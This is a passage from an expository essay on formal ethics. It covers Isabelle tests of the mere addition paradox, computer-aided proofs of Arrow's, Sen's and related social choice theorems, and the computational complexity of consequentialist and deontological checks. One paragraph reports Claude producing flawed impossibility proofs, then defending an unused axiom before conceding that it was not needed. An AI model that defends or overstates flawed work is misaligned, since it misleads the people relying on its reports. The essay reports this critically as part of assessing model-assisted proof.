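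They also tried a rule of David Lewis's that doesn't need best worlds. If giving more to charity is always better, without limit, then no gift is best, and under the other two rules everything is trivially obligatory. Under Lewis's rule, q is obligatory given p if there is a world with both p and q such that every p-world at least as good also has q. So you ought to give over €100, because any gift at least as good as one over €100 is also over €100.

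### What the prover and the model finder returned

Parent and Benzmüller began with the optimal rule. When they assumed that the ranking of worlds is transitive, Sledgehammer derived a contradiction from the three premises. When they dropped that assumption, Nitpick found a model with three worlds. They then tried conditions weaker than transitivity:

- Quasi-transitivity: if a is better than b, and b is better than c, then a is better than c. "Equally good" need not carry over in this way. For example, a dentist's treatments might become more painful in steps too small to notice, so that neighbouring treatments are equally good but the last is clearly worse than the first.
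- Acyclicity: no series of worlds, each better than the next, leads back to where it started.
- Interval order: every world is at least as good as itself, and if a is at least as good as b, and c at least as good as d, then a is at least as good as d or c is at least as good as b. In effect, each world occupies a stretch of a scale, and one world is better than another only if its whole stretch lies higher.

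Interval order implies quasi-transitivity, which implies acyclicity. Parent (2024), in *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Conditional Obligation*, traces quasi-transitivity and acyclicity to attempts to avoid Arrow's theorem, and interval order to work on differences too small for people to notice.

This is what happened to the premises under each rule:

| Condition on the ranking of worlds | Optimal | Maximal | Lewis |
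| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Acyclicity | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Quasi-transitivity | consistent | contradiction if there are finitely many worlds | consistent |
| Interval order | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
| Transitivity | contradiction | contradiction if there are finitely many worlds | contradiction |
| Transitivity and completeness | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |

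In their summary, Parent and Benzmüller recommend either acyclicity or quasi-transitivity as a way to avoid the paradox, whichever rule one adopts. Their results support this for acyclicity, but under the maximal rule, quasi-transitivity avoids the paradox only if there are infinitely many worlds.

Isabelle checked the main file, which covers the general properties of the logic, in 1 minute 50 seconds on an Apple M1 computer with 8 GB of memory. It solved 82 problems, including 40 models that Nitpick found in 15 seconds and 40 results that took Sledgehammer 1 minute 35 seconds. These times don't include the tests of the mere addition paradox, which are in three other files.

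### Better and better worlds without end

The exception for infinitely many worlds is the most surprising result, and the software only partly established it. Sledgehammer found proofs of a contradiction for up to seven worlds and ran out of time on larger numbers. According to the comments in the published code, Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL (Isabelle/HOL dataset)*, Isabelle couldn't rebuild even the seven-world proofs with its own trusted methods. The general proof is by hand. It assumes the maximal rule and quasi-transitivity:

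1. By premise 2, there is a world w₁ that contains A+, and no world with A or A+ is better than it.
2. Premise 3 forbids A+ when the choice is between A+ and B, so some world w₂ with A+ or B is better than w₁. By step 1, w₂ can't contain A or A+, so it contains B.
3. Premise 1 forbids B when the choice is between A and B, so some world w₃ with A or B is better than w₂. By quasi-transitivity w₃ is also better than w₁, so it too contains B and neither A nor A+.
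4. The same reasoning gives a world w₄ that is better than w₃, and so on. No world appears twice, because quasi-transitivity rules out cycles of better worlds.

The premises therefore require an endless series of worlds that contain B, each better than the last. A finite model cannot contain such a series, but an infinite model can. In an infinite model, all three premises can be true even if the ranking is transitive. The proof also settled an open question in logic by showing that, under the maximal rule, some formulas are true only in infinite models.

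Parent and Benzmüller mention allowing an endless series of better worlds as a way to keep transitivity, but they call it questionable. Such a series has no best member, so under the maximal rule everything is obligatory for someone whose options are the worlds in it. Lewis's rule avoids this result, but under his rule transitivity contradicts the premises however many worlds there are.

There is also a moral objection. All the worlds in the series contain 20 people at welfare level 75, so something other than welfare must improve from one world to the next, perhaps art or wildlife. But the premises are supposed to compare populations when other things are equal, and in this model other things improve forever.

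### One world for each population

In the three-world model that Nitpick found for the optimal rule, one world contains B, another contains only A, and the third contains both A and A+. The third world is impossible because A+ has ten people who don't exist in A. Nitpick could use it because the Isabelle file includes no assumption that the populations exclude one another.

An obvious test is to give each population exactly one world of its own. Parent and Benzmüller don't report this test, but it is easy to do by hand. Premise 1 now means that the A-world is better than the B-world, and premise 3 means that the B-world is better than the A+ world. By quasi-transitivity, the A-world is better than the A+ world, which contradicts premise 2. The contradiction arises under all three rules, so of the conditions in the table, only acyclicity still avoids the paradox.

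Quasi-transitivity can be rescued by giving some populations more than one world, but the result is strange. Let A be true at two worlds, A₁ and A₂, let B be true at two others, B₁ and B₂, and let A+ have one world. Suppose that any two of these five worlds are equally good, with three exceptions: A₂ is incomparable with B₁ and with B₂, and B₂ is incomparable with A+. Under the optimal rule all three premises are then true:

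- Of the worlds with A or B, only A₁ is at least as good as all the others, so A is permitted and B is forbidden.
- The worlds with A or A+ are all equally good, so A+ is permitted.
- Of the worlds with A+ or B, only B₁ is at least as good as all the others, so B is permitted and A+ is forbidden.

No world in this model is better than any other, so quasi-transitivity holds trivially. Yet the formula for "A is better than B" is true. Someone who thinks ten excellent lives are better than 20 fairly good ones surely means that a world with the ten is better than a world with the 20. The formulas are consistent, but they no longer express that view.

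Acyclicity works better. With one world for each population, it allows A to be better than B, B to be better than A+, and A+ to be exactly as good as A. A person could hold this view, and it is less extreme than accepting a cycle in which each population is better than the next, but it has its own drawbacks.

One of them is practical. Suppose a planner with this ranking can bring about A+. She would pay a little to switch to B, pay again to switch to A, and then accept a free switch to the equally good A+, ending where she started with less money. Parent reports a claim by the economist Walter Bossert that a condition called Suzumura consistency is necessary and sufficient to avoid such "money pumps". The condition forbids any circle of "at least as good as" that contains even one "better than". This ranking violates it, because the circle from A to B to A+ and back contains two.

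The view also has odd implications when all three populations are available. A and A+ are equally good, but only A is maximal, because B is better than A+. Parent discusses a stricter rule, due to Richard Bradley, on which equally good options must be equally choiceworthy. Under this rule, an option is best only if nothing is better than it or than any option linked to it by a chain of equally good options. A fails because it is as good as A+, and B is better than A+. The other two populations also fail, so no option is best.

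The most serious problem is that the escape depends on the tie between A and A+. Suppose the original ten people in A+ have 101 instead of 100. Everyone in A would then be better off in A+, and the ten extra people would still have lives worth living, so it seems natural to call A+ better than A, not merely as good. B still has the higher average, the higher total and no inequality, so premise 3 is as plausible as before. Now A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, which acyclicity forbids. Two of Arrhenius's theorems use a similar condition, which Thomas calls Dominance Addition. Under this condition, improving everyone's life while adding lives worth living makes a population at least as good. Defenders of acyclicity can accept that, but they have to deny that the change is ever an improvement in cases like this one. I find that harder to believe than the denial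 of premise 1.

*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) proves that acyclicity also conflicts with some other welfare principles, which rank one outcome above another when only part of the population agrees. For example, three people's welfare could change from (3, 2, 1) to (1, 3, 2), then to (2, 1, 3), and then back to (3, 2, 1). Each change benefits two of the three people, so a rule that counts that as an improvement ranks the outcomes in a cycle.

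### Arrhenius's theorems and proofs by language models

The mere addition paradox is much simpler than the theorems it resembles. Searches of preprints and the wider web turn up no Lean or Isabelle proof of any of Arrhenius's six theorems, so it seems nobody has published one. Formalization is further along in voting theory, where Liang's *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* proves Arrow's result in Lean 4 and *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021) describes earlier work.

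Difficulty is probably not the reason, since Thomas's versions of all six proofs fill only about ten pages. A machine-checked version would be useful because Arrhenius's proof of the sixth theorem contains a mistake. It would also show exactly how much transitivity each theorem needs, extending Parent and Benzmüller's experiment to the cases philosophers care about most.

Language models could help find new theorems as well as check old ones. In an informal experiment in 2025–26, a blogger asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for new impossibility proofs in three sessions. One was a proof that uncertainty about which moral theory is true doesn't provide a way around Arrhenius's theorems. Another concerned a theory that values both total welfare and reducing individuals' most serious complaints, but the result followed entirely from the definition of "complaint". The last, about a set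 of conditions on well-behaved AI agents, turned out to be a special case of a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen.

A reader who knew the field found further faults in the work on population ethics. The result about moral uncertainty was fairly obvious, because Arrhenius's theorems apply to any ranking of populations, including one reached by weighing several theories. The proof introduced an axiom about agreement between theories and never used it. Claude admitted that the axiom played "almost no role", then defended it, and then conceded that the result held without it. Another axiom had an "e.g." in its supposedly formal statement, and it applied only to populations that "differ by at most some fixed bounded amount", which is true of any two populations.

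This was a quick trial without a proof checker, and models have improved so fast at mathematics that it is poor evidence of what they can do now. Isabelle or Lean would have rejected the axiom with the "e.g." in it, and rerunning the proof without the unused axiom would have shown that it wasn't needed. A person who knows the subject still has to judge whether a correct theorem is too obvious to be interesting.

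## Combining many people's rankings: Arrow, Sen and computer-found theorems

A population axiology starts from numbers that measure how good each life is. In theories of democracy and much of welfare economics, the starting point is only each person's ranking of the options, and the goal is to combine these into a ranking for the whole group. Social choice theory studies the rules for doing this, and researchers have applied provers and solvers to its theorems more than to those about populations.

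### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose three councillors have to choose between a clinic, a school and a park:

| Councillor | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | clinic | school | park |
| Ben | school | park | clinic |
| Cara | park | clinic | school |

Ann and Cara prefer the clinic to the school, Ann and Ben prefer the school to the park, and Ben and Cara prefer the park to the clinic. Each councillor's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described it in 1785. If "better" means "preferred by most people", then "better" is not transitive.

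Wiedijk, in *Formalizing Arrow's theorem*, considers two obvious repairs. The first is to treat all the options in a cycle as equally good. But if Cara then moves the clinic to the top of her list, the cycle disappears, and the majority ranks the clinic first, the school second and the park third. The school, which was tied with the park, is now above it, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

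The other repair is to call two options equally good unless everyone agrees which is better. Suppose all three councillors prefer the clinic to the park but disagree about how the school compares with each. The school then counts as equal to both, yet the clinic is better than the park, so transitivity fails again.

### Arrow's theorem and its proof

In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that cleverer repairs fail too. His theorem is about rules that turn the rankings of a finite number of voters into a group ranking of three or more options. No rule meets all of these conditions:

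- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the voters have.
- Ordering: the group ranking is always transitive and complete.
- Unanimity: if every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose preferences the group always follows.

The proof assumes the first four conditions and finds a dictator. This version, with three options and no ties, follows a proof by the economist John Geanakoplos that Wiedijk formalized:

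1. If every voter puts the clinic either first or last, the group does too. Suppose instead that the group put the clinic in the middle, with the school above it and the park below. Let every voter move the park above the school, leaving the clinic where it is. Nobody has changed their view of the clinic and the school, or of the clinic and the park, so by independence the group still ranks the school above the clinic and the clinic above the park. But everyone now prefers the park to the school, so by unanimity the group must too, which is a contradiction. The same argument works with the school and the park swapped.
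2. Now put the clinic last on every list, so that it is last for the group. Let the voters move it from last to first, one at a time. By step 1 it is always first or last for the group, and it ends up first. So there is a voter, say Dee, whose move takes it from last to first for the group.
3. Dee dictates the order of the school and the park. Suppose she prefers the school, whatever the others think. Put the clinic between the two on her list, first on the lists of everyone who moved before her, and last on the lists of everyone after her. All voters now rank the school and the clinic as they did just before Dee's move, when the clinic was last for the group, so the group prefers the school to the clinic. They rank the clinic and the park as they did just after her move, when the clinic was first, so the group prefers the clinic to the park. By transitivity, it prefers the school to the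 park. Moving the clinic changed nobody's view of those two, so by independence the group preferred the school all along.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 with the park in place of the clinic gives a voter who dictates the order of the clinic and the school. This must be Dee, because her move in step 2 reversed the group's order of those two while everyone else's list stayed the same. Repeating the steps with the school in place of the clinic shows that she dictates the remaining pair as well.

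This argument needs at least three options. With two, majority voting works well, and Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats the options alike and always responds when a voter changes her mind in an option's favour. Li (2022) checked May's result in the proof assistant Coq in *Formalizing May's Theorem*.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that even a little personal liberty can conflict with unanimity. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either a prude reads it, a lewd man reads it, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

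- Whether the prude reads it or nobody does is the prude's own business, so it is better that nobody reads it than that he does.
- Whether the lewd man reads it or nobody does is the lewd man's business, so it is better that he reads it than that nobody does.
- Both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by unanimity that is better.

Each of the three outcomes is therefore worse than one of the others. As stated in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow’s and other impossibility theorems* (Tang and Lin 2009), the general theorem needs only two people who each have the final say over at least one pair of options. It doesn't require independence or a transitive group ranking, only that every set of options has a best member. So acyclicity, which offers a way out of the mere addition paradox, doesn't help here.

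The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that rights are not part of the ranking, because they settle some matters before anyone ranks what is left. On his view, the prude leaves the book alone and the lewd man reads it, even though both would have preferred the reverse. Sen instead blamed the unanimity condition, since some preferences are about other people's private lives and perhaps shouldn't count. On either view, an outcome isn't always right just because everyone prefers it.

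### Voting against your own preferences

Arrow's theorem takes the voters' rankings as given, but voters can lie about them. Suppose two people vote for the clinic, two for the school and one for the park, and ties go to the clinic. If the park's supporter prefers the school to the clinic, she does better by voting for the school. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that every rule for choosing a single winner sometimes lets a voter gain by lying, unless the rule is a dictatorship or fewer than three options can ever win.

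Nipkow's *Social Choice Theory in HOL* uses Isabelle to derive the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem. The proof starts with a voting rule under which no voter can gain by lying. It compares each pair of options by moving both to the top of every voter's list and checking which one wins. These comparisons form a group ranking that meets Arrow's first four conditions, so the ranking has a dictator. That voter's favourite also always wins under the original rule.

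### From 10²⁸ rules to a one-second search

Tang and Lin found a way for a computer to do part of Arrow's proof. Suppose some rule for many voters and many options met all of Arrow's conditions. Making two of the voters always vote alike turns it into a rule for one voter fewer, and putting one option at the bottom of every list turns it into a rule for one option fewer. Tang and Lin proved that, for a suitable choice of voters or option, the smaller rule still meets the conditions. So if a computer shows that no rule works for two voters and three options, no rule works for more voters or options.

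Even this small case is too large to check rule by rule. There are six strict rankings of three options, so two voters can have 36 combinations of rankings. A rule assigns one of the six rankings to each combination, which makes 6³⁶ possible rules, or about 10²⁸. Tang and Lin instead wrote the conditions as a formula with 35,973 yes-or-no variables, and a SAT solver showed in less than a second that no assignment of values satisfies it. A separate program, which built rules step by step and backtracked whenever one broke a condition, found exactly two rules that satisfy unanimity and independence, one with each voter as dictator.

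They then dropped unanimity and found, to their surprise, that only 94 of the 10²⁸ rules satisfy independence. Two are dictatorships, and two always produce the opposite of one voter's ranking. Six ignore the voters, and the other 84 switch between two rankings that differ only in the order of one pair. In Arrow's theorem, therefore, independence excludes almost every rule, and unanimity excludes only another 92, which nobody would want.

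In his lecture slides *Automated Reasoning 3*, Endriss (2024) notes that Tang and Lin concentrated on the reduction, but that their idea of automating the small case turned out to matter more. He had used that idea himself to search for new theorems. In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2014) studied how someone who ranks single options should rank sets of options when she doesn't know which member of a set she will get. A voter faces this question when an election might end in a tie.

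Researchers used a program to test about a million combinations of 20 axioms from the literature, with up to eight options. They had first proved that, for axioms of a certain logical form, a contradiction that arises with a few options also arises with any larger number. Testing every case separately would have taken roughly 100 days at one second each. By skipping cases whose answers followed from earlier ones, the program finished in about a day and found 84 impossibility theorems. Some were already known or followed easily from others.

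The most striking one concerned four axioms that an article published in 2000 had claimed to characterize a particular way of ranking sets. Another economist noticed in 2003 that this ranking violates one of the axioms. The search showed that no transitive ranking satisfies all four, and the proof is short. Suppose that you prefer the clinic to the school, the school to the park and the park to a statue:

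1. You dislike uncertainty, so the school for certain is better than {clinic, park}. Adding the same option to two sets must never reverse your preference, so {school, statue} is at least as good as {clinic, park, statue}.
2. {park, statue} is better than the statue alone, because it adds the chance of something better. Adding the clinic to both, {clinic, park, statue} is at least as good as {clinic, statue}.
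3. {clinic, statue} is better than {school, statue}, because the clinic is better than the school.

Lines 2 and 3 make {clinic, park, statue} better than {school, statue}, which contradicts line 1.

### Gaps in the published proofs

Work with proof assistants has exposed smaller faults in famous arguments. Nipkow wanted to formalize the third of three short proofs of Arrow's theorem that Geanakoplos circulated in 2001. The proof relies on the lemma that if every voter ranks one pair of options in one election the same way as a second pair in another election, the group does too. Geanakoplos's argument for the lemma left out cases in which the pairs overlap, for example when the better option in one pair is the worse option in the other. Nipkow wrote to him in 2002, but the version published in 2005 still omitted some of these cases, and so did a 2007 textbook chapter based on it. The lemma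 is true, and Nipkow supplied the missing cases.

Wiedijk formalized the first of the three proofs in the Mizar system. It took him three days, after two days on a false start. He and Nipkow independently found the same small omission in step 1. If ties are possible, the option that the group ranks no lower than the clinic might be the same as the option it ranks no higher, and the proof then needs an extra argument.

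People had found more serious errors without computers. In *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*, Wesley Holliday, Chase Norman and Eric Pacuit list published claims that turned out to have counterexamples, including Arrow's original statement of his theorem for more than three options. The list also includes a generalization of the theorem to infinite populations by the logician Richard Routley, who complained in 1979 that the theorem's standard proofs were invalid.

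### Giving up independence

Independence is the condition most responsible for the impossibility, so it is a natural one to drop. The Borda rule, which gives an option points for its place on each voter's list, drops it. So does Split Cycle, the voting method that Holliday and his colleagues used to test their Lean library. Under Split Cycle, one option defeats another if a majority prefers it, unless the two belong to a majority cycle in which no margin is smaller than the one between them.

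Suppose the clinic beats the school by five votes, the school beats the park by three, and the park beats the clinic by one. Split Cycle discards the park's victory, the narrowest in the cycle, so the clinic wins. Whether the park defeats the clinic therefore depends on how people voted about the school, which violates independence. In the councillors' original cycle, all the margins are equal, so no option defeats another and all three tie.

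Split Cycle needs only people's rankings, and those rankings don't have to be coherent. While checking the method's properties in Lean, Holliday and his colleagues noticed that most of the proofs assume only that no voter prefers each of two options to the other. The exception was the proof of unanimity, which assumes that no voter's preferences form a cycle.

### Comparing how much people care

A ranking doesn't show how much a person cares. Suppose that these numbers measure how much each councillor would benefit:

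| | Clinic | School | Park |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cara | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 5 |

Each councillor's ranking is the same as before, but the clinic now has the highest total. Adding up benefits always gives a transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator, and the totals for two options don't depend on a third. But it works only if everyone's numbers are on the same scale. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten leaves his ranking unchanged and makes the totals 21, 32 and 23, so the school wins. Sen proved that if each person's numbers are on a separate scale, with no way to compare them, Arrow's conclusion still holds.

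Different theories require different comparisons between people. Adding up benefits requires knowing how one person's gain compares in size with another's loss, while giving priority to the worst-off requires knowing only who is worse off than whom.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up people's utilities. He assumed that each person, and a planner who acts for everyone, ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else is. The planner's valuation is then a function of everyone's utilities alone. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between two outcomes. Each person's expected utility is the average of their utilities from the two outcomes, and the planner's valuation is the average of her valuations of them. The function must therefore preserve averages, and only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant,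 does that.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights on people's utilities. A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to an AI that would act on what humanity would want on reflection ("coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV). Opponents of adding up utilities often object that a "utility monster", someone who gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, would receive everything. The post correctly replies that a small enough weight on the monster's utility prevents this, but the weights then determine how much each person counts, which is the moral question the theorem seemed to answer. Sen also objected that Harsanyi's utilities represent people's choices between gambles, which may not measure how well their lives go.

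A reader's comment on the post challenges Harsanyi's premise that the planner should rank gambles by expected utility. Suppose one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn it into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. To leave neither worse off than if they fought, an AI has to prefer a coin toss to certain victory for either side. But no one who ranks gambles by expected utility can prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes. People who care about fair chances may therefore reject the premise.

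### Limiting the preferences people can have

Another way to avoid cycles is to apply a rule only where people's preferences have a suitable pattern. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles if the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Preferences about the size of a budget often fit this pattern.

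When voters are lined up by their favourite budgets, the middle voter's favourite beats any other budget in a majority vote. She and everyone who wants more prefer it to any smaller budget, she and everyone who wants less prefer it to any larger one, and each group is a majority. The rule uses only people's rankings, but someone has to establish that one line fits everybody. No line fits the councillors' preferences, because each of the three projects is somebody's last choice, and nobody whose preferences fit such a line ranks the middle of three options last.

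### Leaving it to chance

A random dictatorship picks a voter at random and chooses her favourite option. For the councillors, each project then has a one-in-three chance. No voter can gain by lying, and all voters have the same influence. But if the chosen voter ranks the clinic and the school equal first, the rule might pick the school even though everyone else prefers the clinic. Random serial dictatorship fixes this by letting the remaining voters, in random order, narrow down the tied options.

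Even that rule can give people a lottery that they would all exchange for another. Eberl's *Verifying Randomised Social Choice* describes a theorem by Brandl and colleagues showing that fair rules can't avoid this problem without sometimes rewarding lies. With at least four voters and four options, no rule for choosing lotteries treats voters alike, treats options alike, never gives a voter a better lottery for lying, and never picks a lottery when another would be at least as good for everyone and better for someone. One lottery is better than another for a voter if its expected utility is at least as high on every utility scale that fits her ranking, and higher on some.

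Four voters can rank four options, with ties, in 31,640,625 combinations. Using a solver and a Java program that nobody had verified, Brandl's team found 47 combinations that were enough for a contradiction. Eberl derived the conditions again in Isabelle and worked out a human-readable proof. He also found a mistake in an earlier paper, which had claimed a weaker theorem about rules that agree with random dictatorship whenever every voter has a single favourite. The proof for four voters was correct, but the usual method of extending it to more voters failed, so the corrected theorem has an added assumption.

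Randomization needs no comparisons between people, but it gives a 1% minority a 1% chance of getting its way, however bad the result would be for everyone else. It also chooses an option without ranking the options, so it can't determine which outcome is morally better.

### Leaving some options unranked

The rule that two options are equally good unless everyone prefers the same one fails because "equally good" has to be transitive. Calling the options incomparable avoids this problem, because incomparability doesn't have to be transitive. If everyone prefers the clinic to the park but people disagree about where the school ranks, the group can rank the clinic above the park and leave the school unranked. This approach meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness, and it requires only people's rankings.

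The drawback is that one dissenter can prevent the group from ranking two options. In 1984 the economist John Weymark showed that any rule that gives up completeness but keeps Arrow's other requirements has a similar drawback. Some set of voters decides the ranking of two options whenever they all agree, and each of them can block a ranking opposite to their own. That set might include everyone or only a few people, so a fair rule can give up completeness only by giving many people a veto.

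### The moral theories these theorems constrain

Arrow's theorem applies most directly to theories that define the better outcome by people's rankings alone, including the view that the majority's preference determines what is right. Defenders of these theories can't keep all of Arrow's five conditions. Kant and Gewirth don't derive duties from people's rankings, so the theorem doesn't affect their arguments. Sen's paradox applies to anyone who defends rights and also holds that an outcome is better if everyone prefers it.

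Utilitarians who think welfare can be compared between people use more information than Arrow's rules allow, so his theorem doesn't apply to them. It would apply if comparisons were impossible, as many economists came to believe after Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that they had no scientific basis. But people make rough comparisons all the time, as when a nurse decides which patient is in more pain, and Sen pointed out that these can be enough. If Ann's and Cara's numbers are on the same scale, the clinic has the highest total unless one unit on Ben's scale is worth at least four and a half of theirs. A utilitarian who is sure it is worth less than that can choose the clinic without knowing the exact figure.

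## How hard it is to compute the best action

A utilitarian who can compare different people's welfare escapes Arrow's theorem, but still has to find the action that produces the most welfare. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, helps show when that search becomes unmanageable and which other moral theories have the same problem.

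### Easy, hard and unsolvable problems

Suppose a relief coordinator has a list of n possible measures to take after a flood, such as opening a shelter in the school. If the measures don't affect one another, she can go through the list once and keep every measure that does more good than harm, which takes n steps. Checking every pair of measures for conflicts takes n(n − 1)/2 steps, or 1,770 for 60 measures. Both tasks take polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Computer scientists call such problems tractable.

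Suppose some measures conflict, because the school can't be both a shelter and a warehouse, and she wants the largest set without conflicts. The obvious method is to check all 2ⁿ sets, which takes exponential time because each extra measure doubles the work.

If someone proposes a set of 20 measures, she can quickly check that it has no conflicts. The class NP consists of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, and the class P consists of those it can solve in polynomial time. Her problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

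Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them in every case, however long it runs. Suppose the coordinator could let a computer program schedule the boats, which helps only if the program eventually finishes. Determining whether a program will finish is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The algorithm would be wrong about that program.

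### From single actions to plans

Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, works through a series of increasingly hard problems for consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. He begins by giving the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question about how good an outcome would be. The agent then has nothing to predict and only has to ask enough questions:

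| Problem | Questions for n actions | Questions for 10 actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single action | n | 10 |
| Best plan of one or two actions | n(n + 1)/2 | 55 |
| Best plan of one or two actions, if order matters | n² | 100 |
| Best plan of any length | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,023 |
| Best plan of any length, if order matters | about 2.7 × n! | 9,864,100 |

Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and no plan repeats an action. Four actions can form 15 non-empty sets but 64 ordered plans: four with one action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with four.

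A computer that checks a billion plans a second needs about one second to compare every combination that can be chosen from 30 actions, 13 days for 50 actions and 37 years for 60. Stenseke's paper gives 37 billion years for a similar example, a salad bar with 60 ingredients, because it assumes a rate of one salad a second. If the order of actions matters, the same computer needs about 210 years for just 20 actions. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more actions in the same time, and fewer if order matters.

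An agent would have to ask about all 2ⁿ − 1 sets of actions even if P = NP. Stenseke lets the oracle assign any value to any set, so the values the agent has learned reveal nothing about the rest, and any set she leaves out may be the best. Whether P = NP matters when the values follow from a short description, such as the coordinator's list of conflicts, because a clever method might exploit that description. Most real decisions have some structure of this kind. A relief worker knows that handing out blankets won't interfere with repairing a bridge, so she never has to consider most combinations separately.

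### Predicting what will happen

Real agents have no oracle and must predict outcomes. They often use a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it influences and a table of probabilities for each event. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the staff at a tram station are stressed, and whether a runaway tram is heading for five people or for one. A computer can find the probability of any of these by adding up at most 2⁸ = 256 combinations. For 60 variables, the same method could need 2⁶⁰ combinations. Faster methods exist, but finding the exact probability is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it.

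Some networks are easy to compute with. If the variables form a chain, in which each event directly influences only the next, the computation grows in proportion to the chain's length. Fast approximation is also possible if none of the probabilities in the tables is extreme. But real situations may not meet these conditions, and a consequentialist who leaves out probabilities close to zero will ignore rare disasters.

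Decisions spread over time are harder. Suppose a doctor chooses each day whether to treat a patient or wait, and then sees only whether the patient has a fever. A complete plan specifies what to do after every possible series of observations. A five-day plan contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices, so there are about two billion possible plans, which our computer could compare in two seconds. A six-day plan contains 63 choices, and comparing all the possible plans would take 292 years.

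Better methods than this exist, but the general problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of days is finite. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class and are at least as hard as anything in NP.

Finding the best plan is undecidable if there is no last day. This matters to consequentialists who care about the whole future. An agent can avoid this problem by discounting, for example by giving each year's welfare 99% of the weight of the year before. Everything after some distant date then makes almost no difference, so the agent can ignore it and still get as close as it likes to the best plan. But discounting treats people's welfare as less important merely because they live later, which many utilitarians reject.

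### Checking a plan that someone has already made

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, work out how hard it is to check whether a plan an agent already has is permissible under several moral principles. They describe a situation as a list of facts and an action by the facts it changes. Facts and actions each have a positive, negative or zero value, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its facts.

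| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | polynomial |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions wouldn't prevent any harm in the outcome | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | no action is bad in itself, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the outcome has positive value | co-NP-complete |
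| Asimov's first law | no other plan would prevent any harm in the outcome | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | no outcome within reach is better | PSPACE-complete |

The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers are quick to check. Asimov's law, from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, says that a robot may not harm people or allow them to come to harm through inaction.

It can be hard to compute whether a plan satisfies the do-no-harm principle, because several actions can each be enough to cause the same harm. Suppose a robot's plan includes switching on a lamp and lighting a candle, and either light would wake a patient. The robot would have to leave out both actions to let the patient sleep. To find out whether its plan causes harm, the robot may therefore have to test every combination of actions it could leave out, and a plan with 20 actions has over a million combinations.

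To prove that no known method avoids this in general, Lindner and colleagues turn a logical formula into a plan. Each of the plan's first actions makes one variable true, and leaving it out keeps the variable false. The harm is avoidable only if some choice of actions makes the formula true, and deciding whether a formula can be true is the NP-complete problem that SAT solvers work on. (As printed, one action in the proof causes the harm it ought to prevent, but that is easy to correct.)

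The proof for utilitarianism starts from any planning puzzle. It adds one action that is always available and produces one unit of value, and another that produces one more unit but is available only once the puzzle is solved. Nothing else has any value. The plan "take the first unit and stop" is then permissible only if the puzzle has no solution. A method for checking whether plans are permissible under utilitarianism could therefore also determine which planning puzzles have solutions, a PSPACE-complete problem.

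Although Asimov's law is a rule, checking whether a plan satisfies it is as hard as checking whether the plan satisfies utilitarianism. Both checks require comparing the plan with every alternative, whereas checking the do-no-harm principle requires comparing it only with shortened versions of itself.

Checking a plan against deontology is easy because someone has already labelled each action as good, bad or neutral. In the model of the footbridge case, where pushing a man in front of a tram saves five others, pushing is assigned a value of −1 in advance. The hard part is choosing the labels. Kant's test of maxims is one way to choose them, but no algorithm can complete it in every case.

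Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found that consequentialism and deontology belong to equivalent complexity classes and that hedonism is easier than either. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, say this conflicts with the results about plans. But both can be right, because the two papers state the theories' requirements differently, and the complexity of deontology depends on what a deontologist is required to compute.

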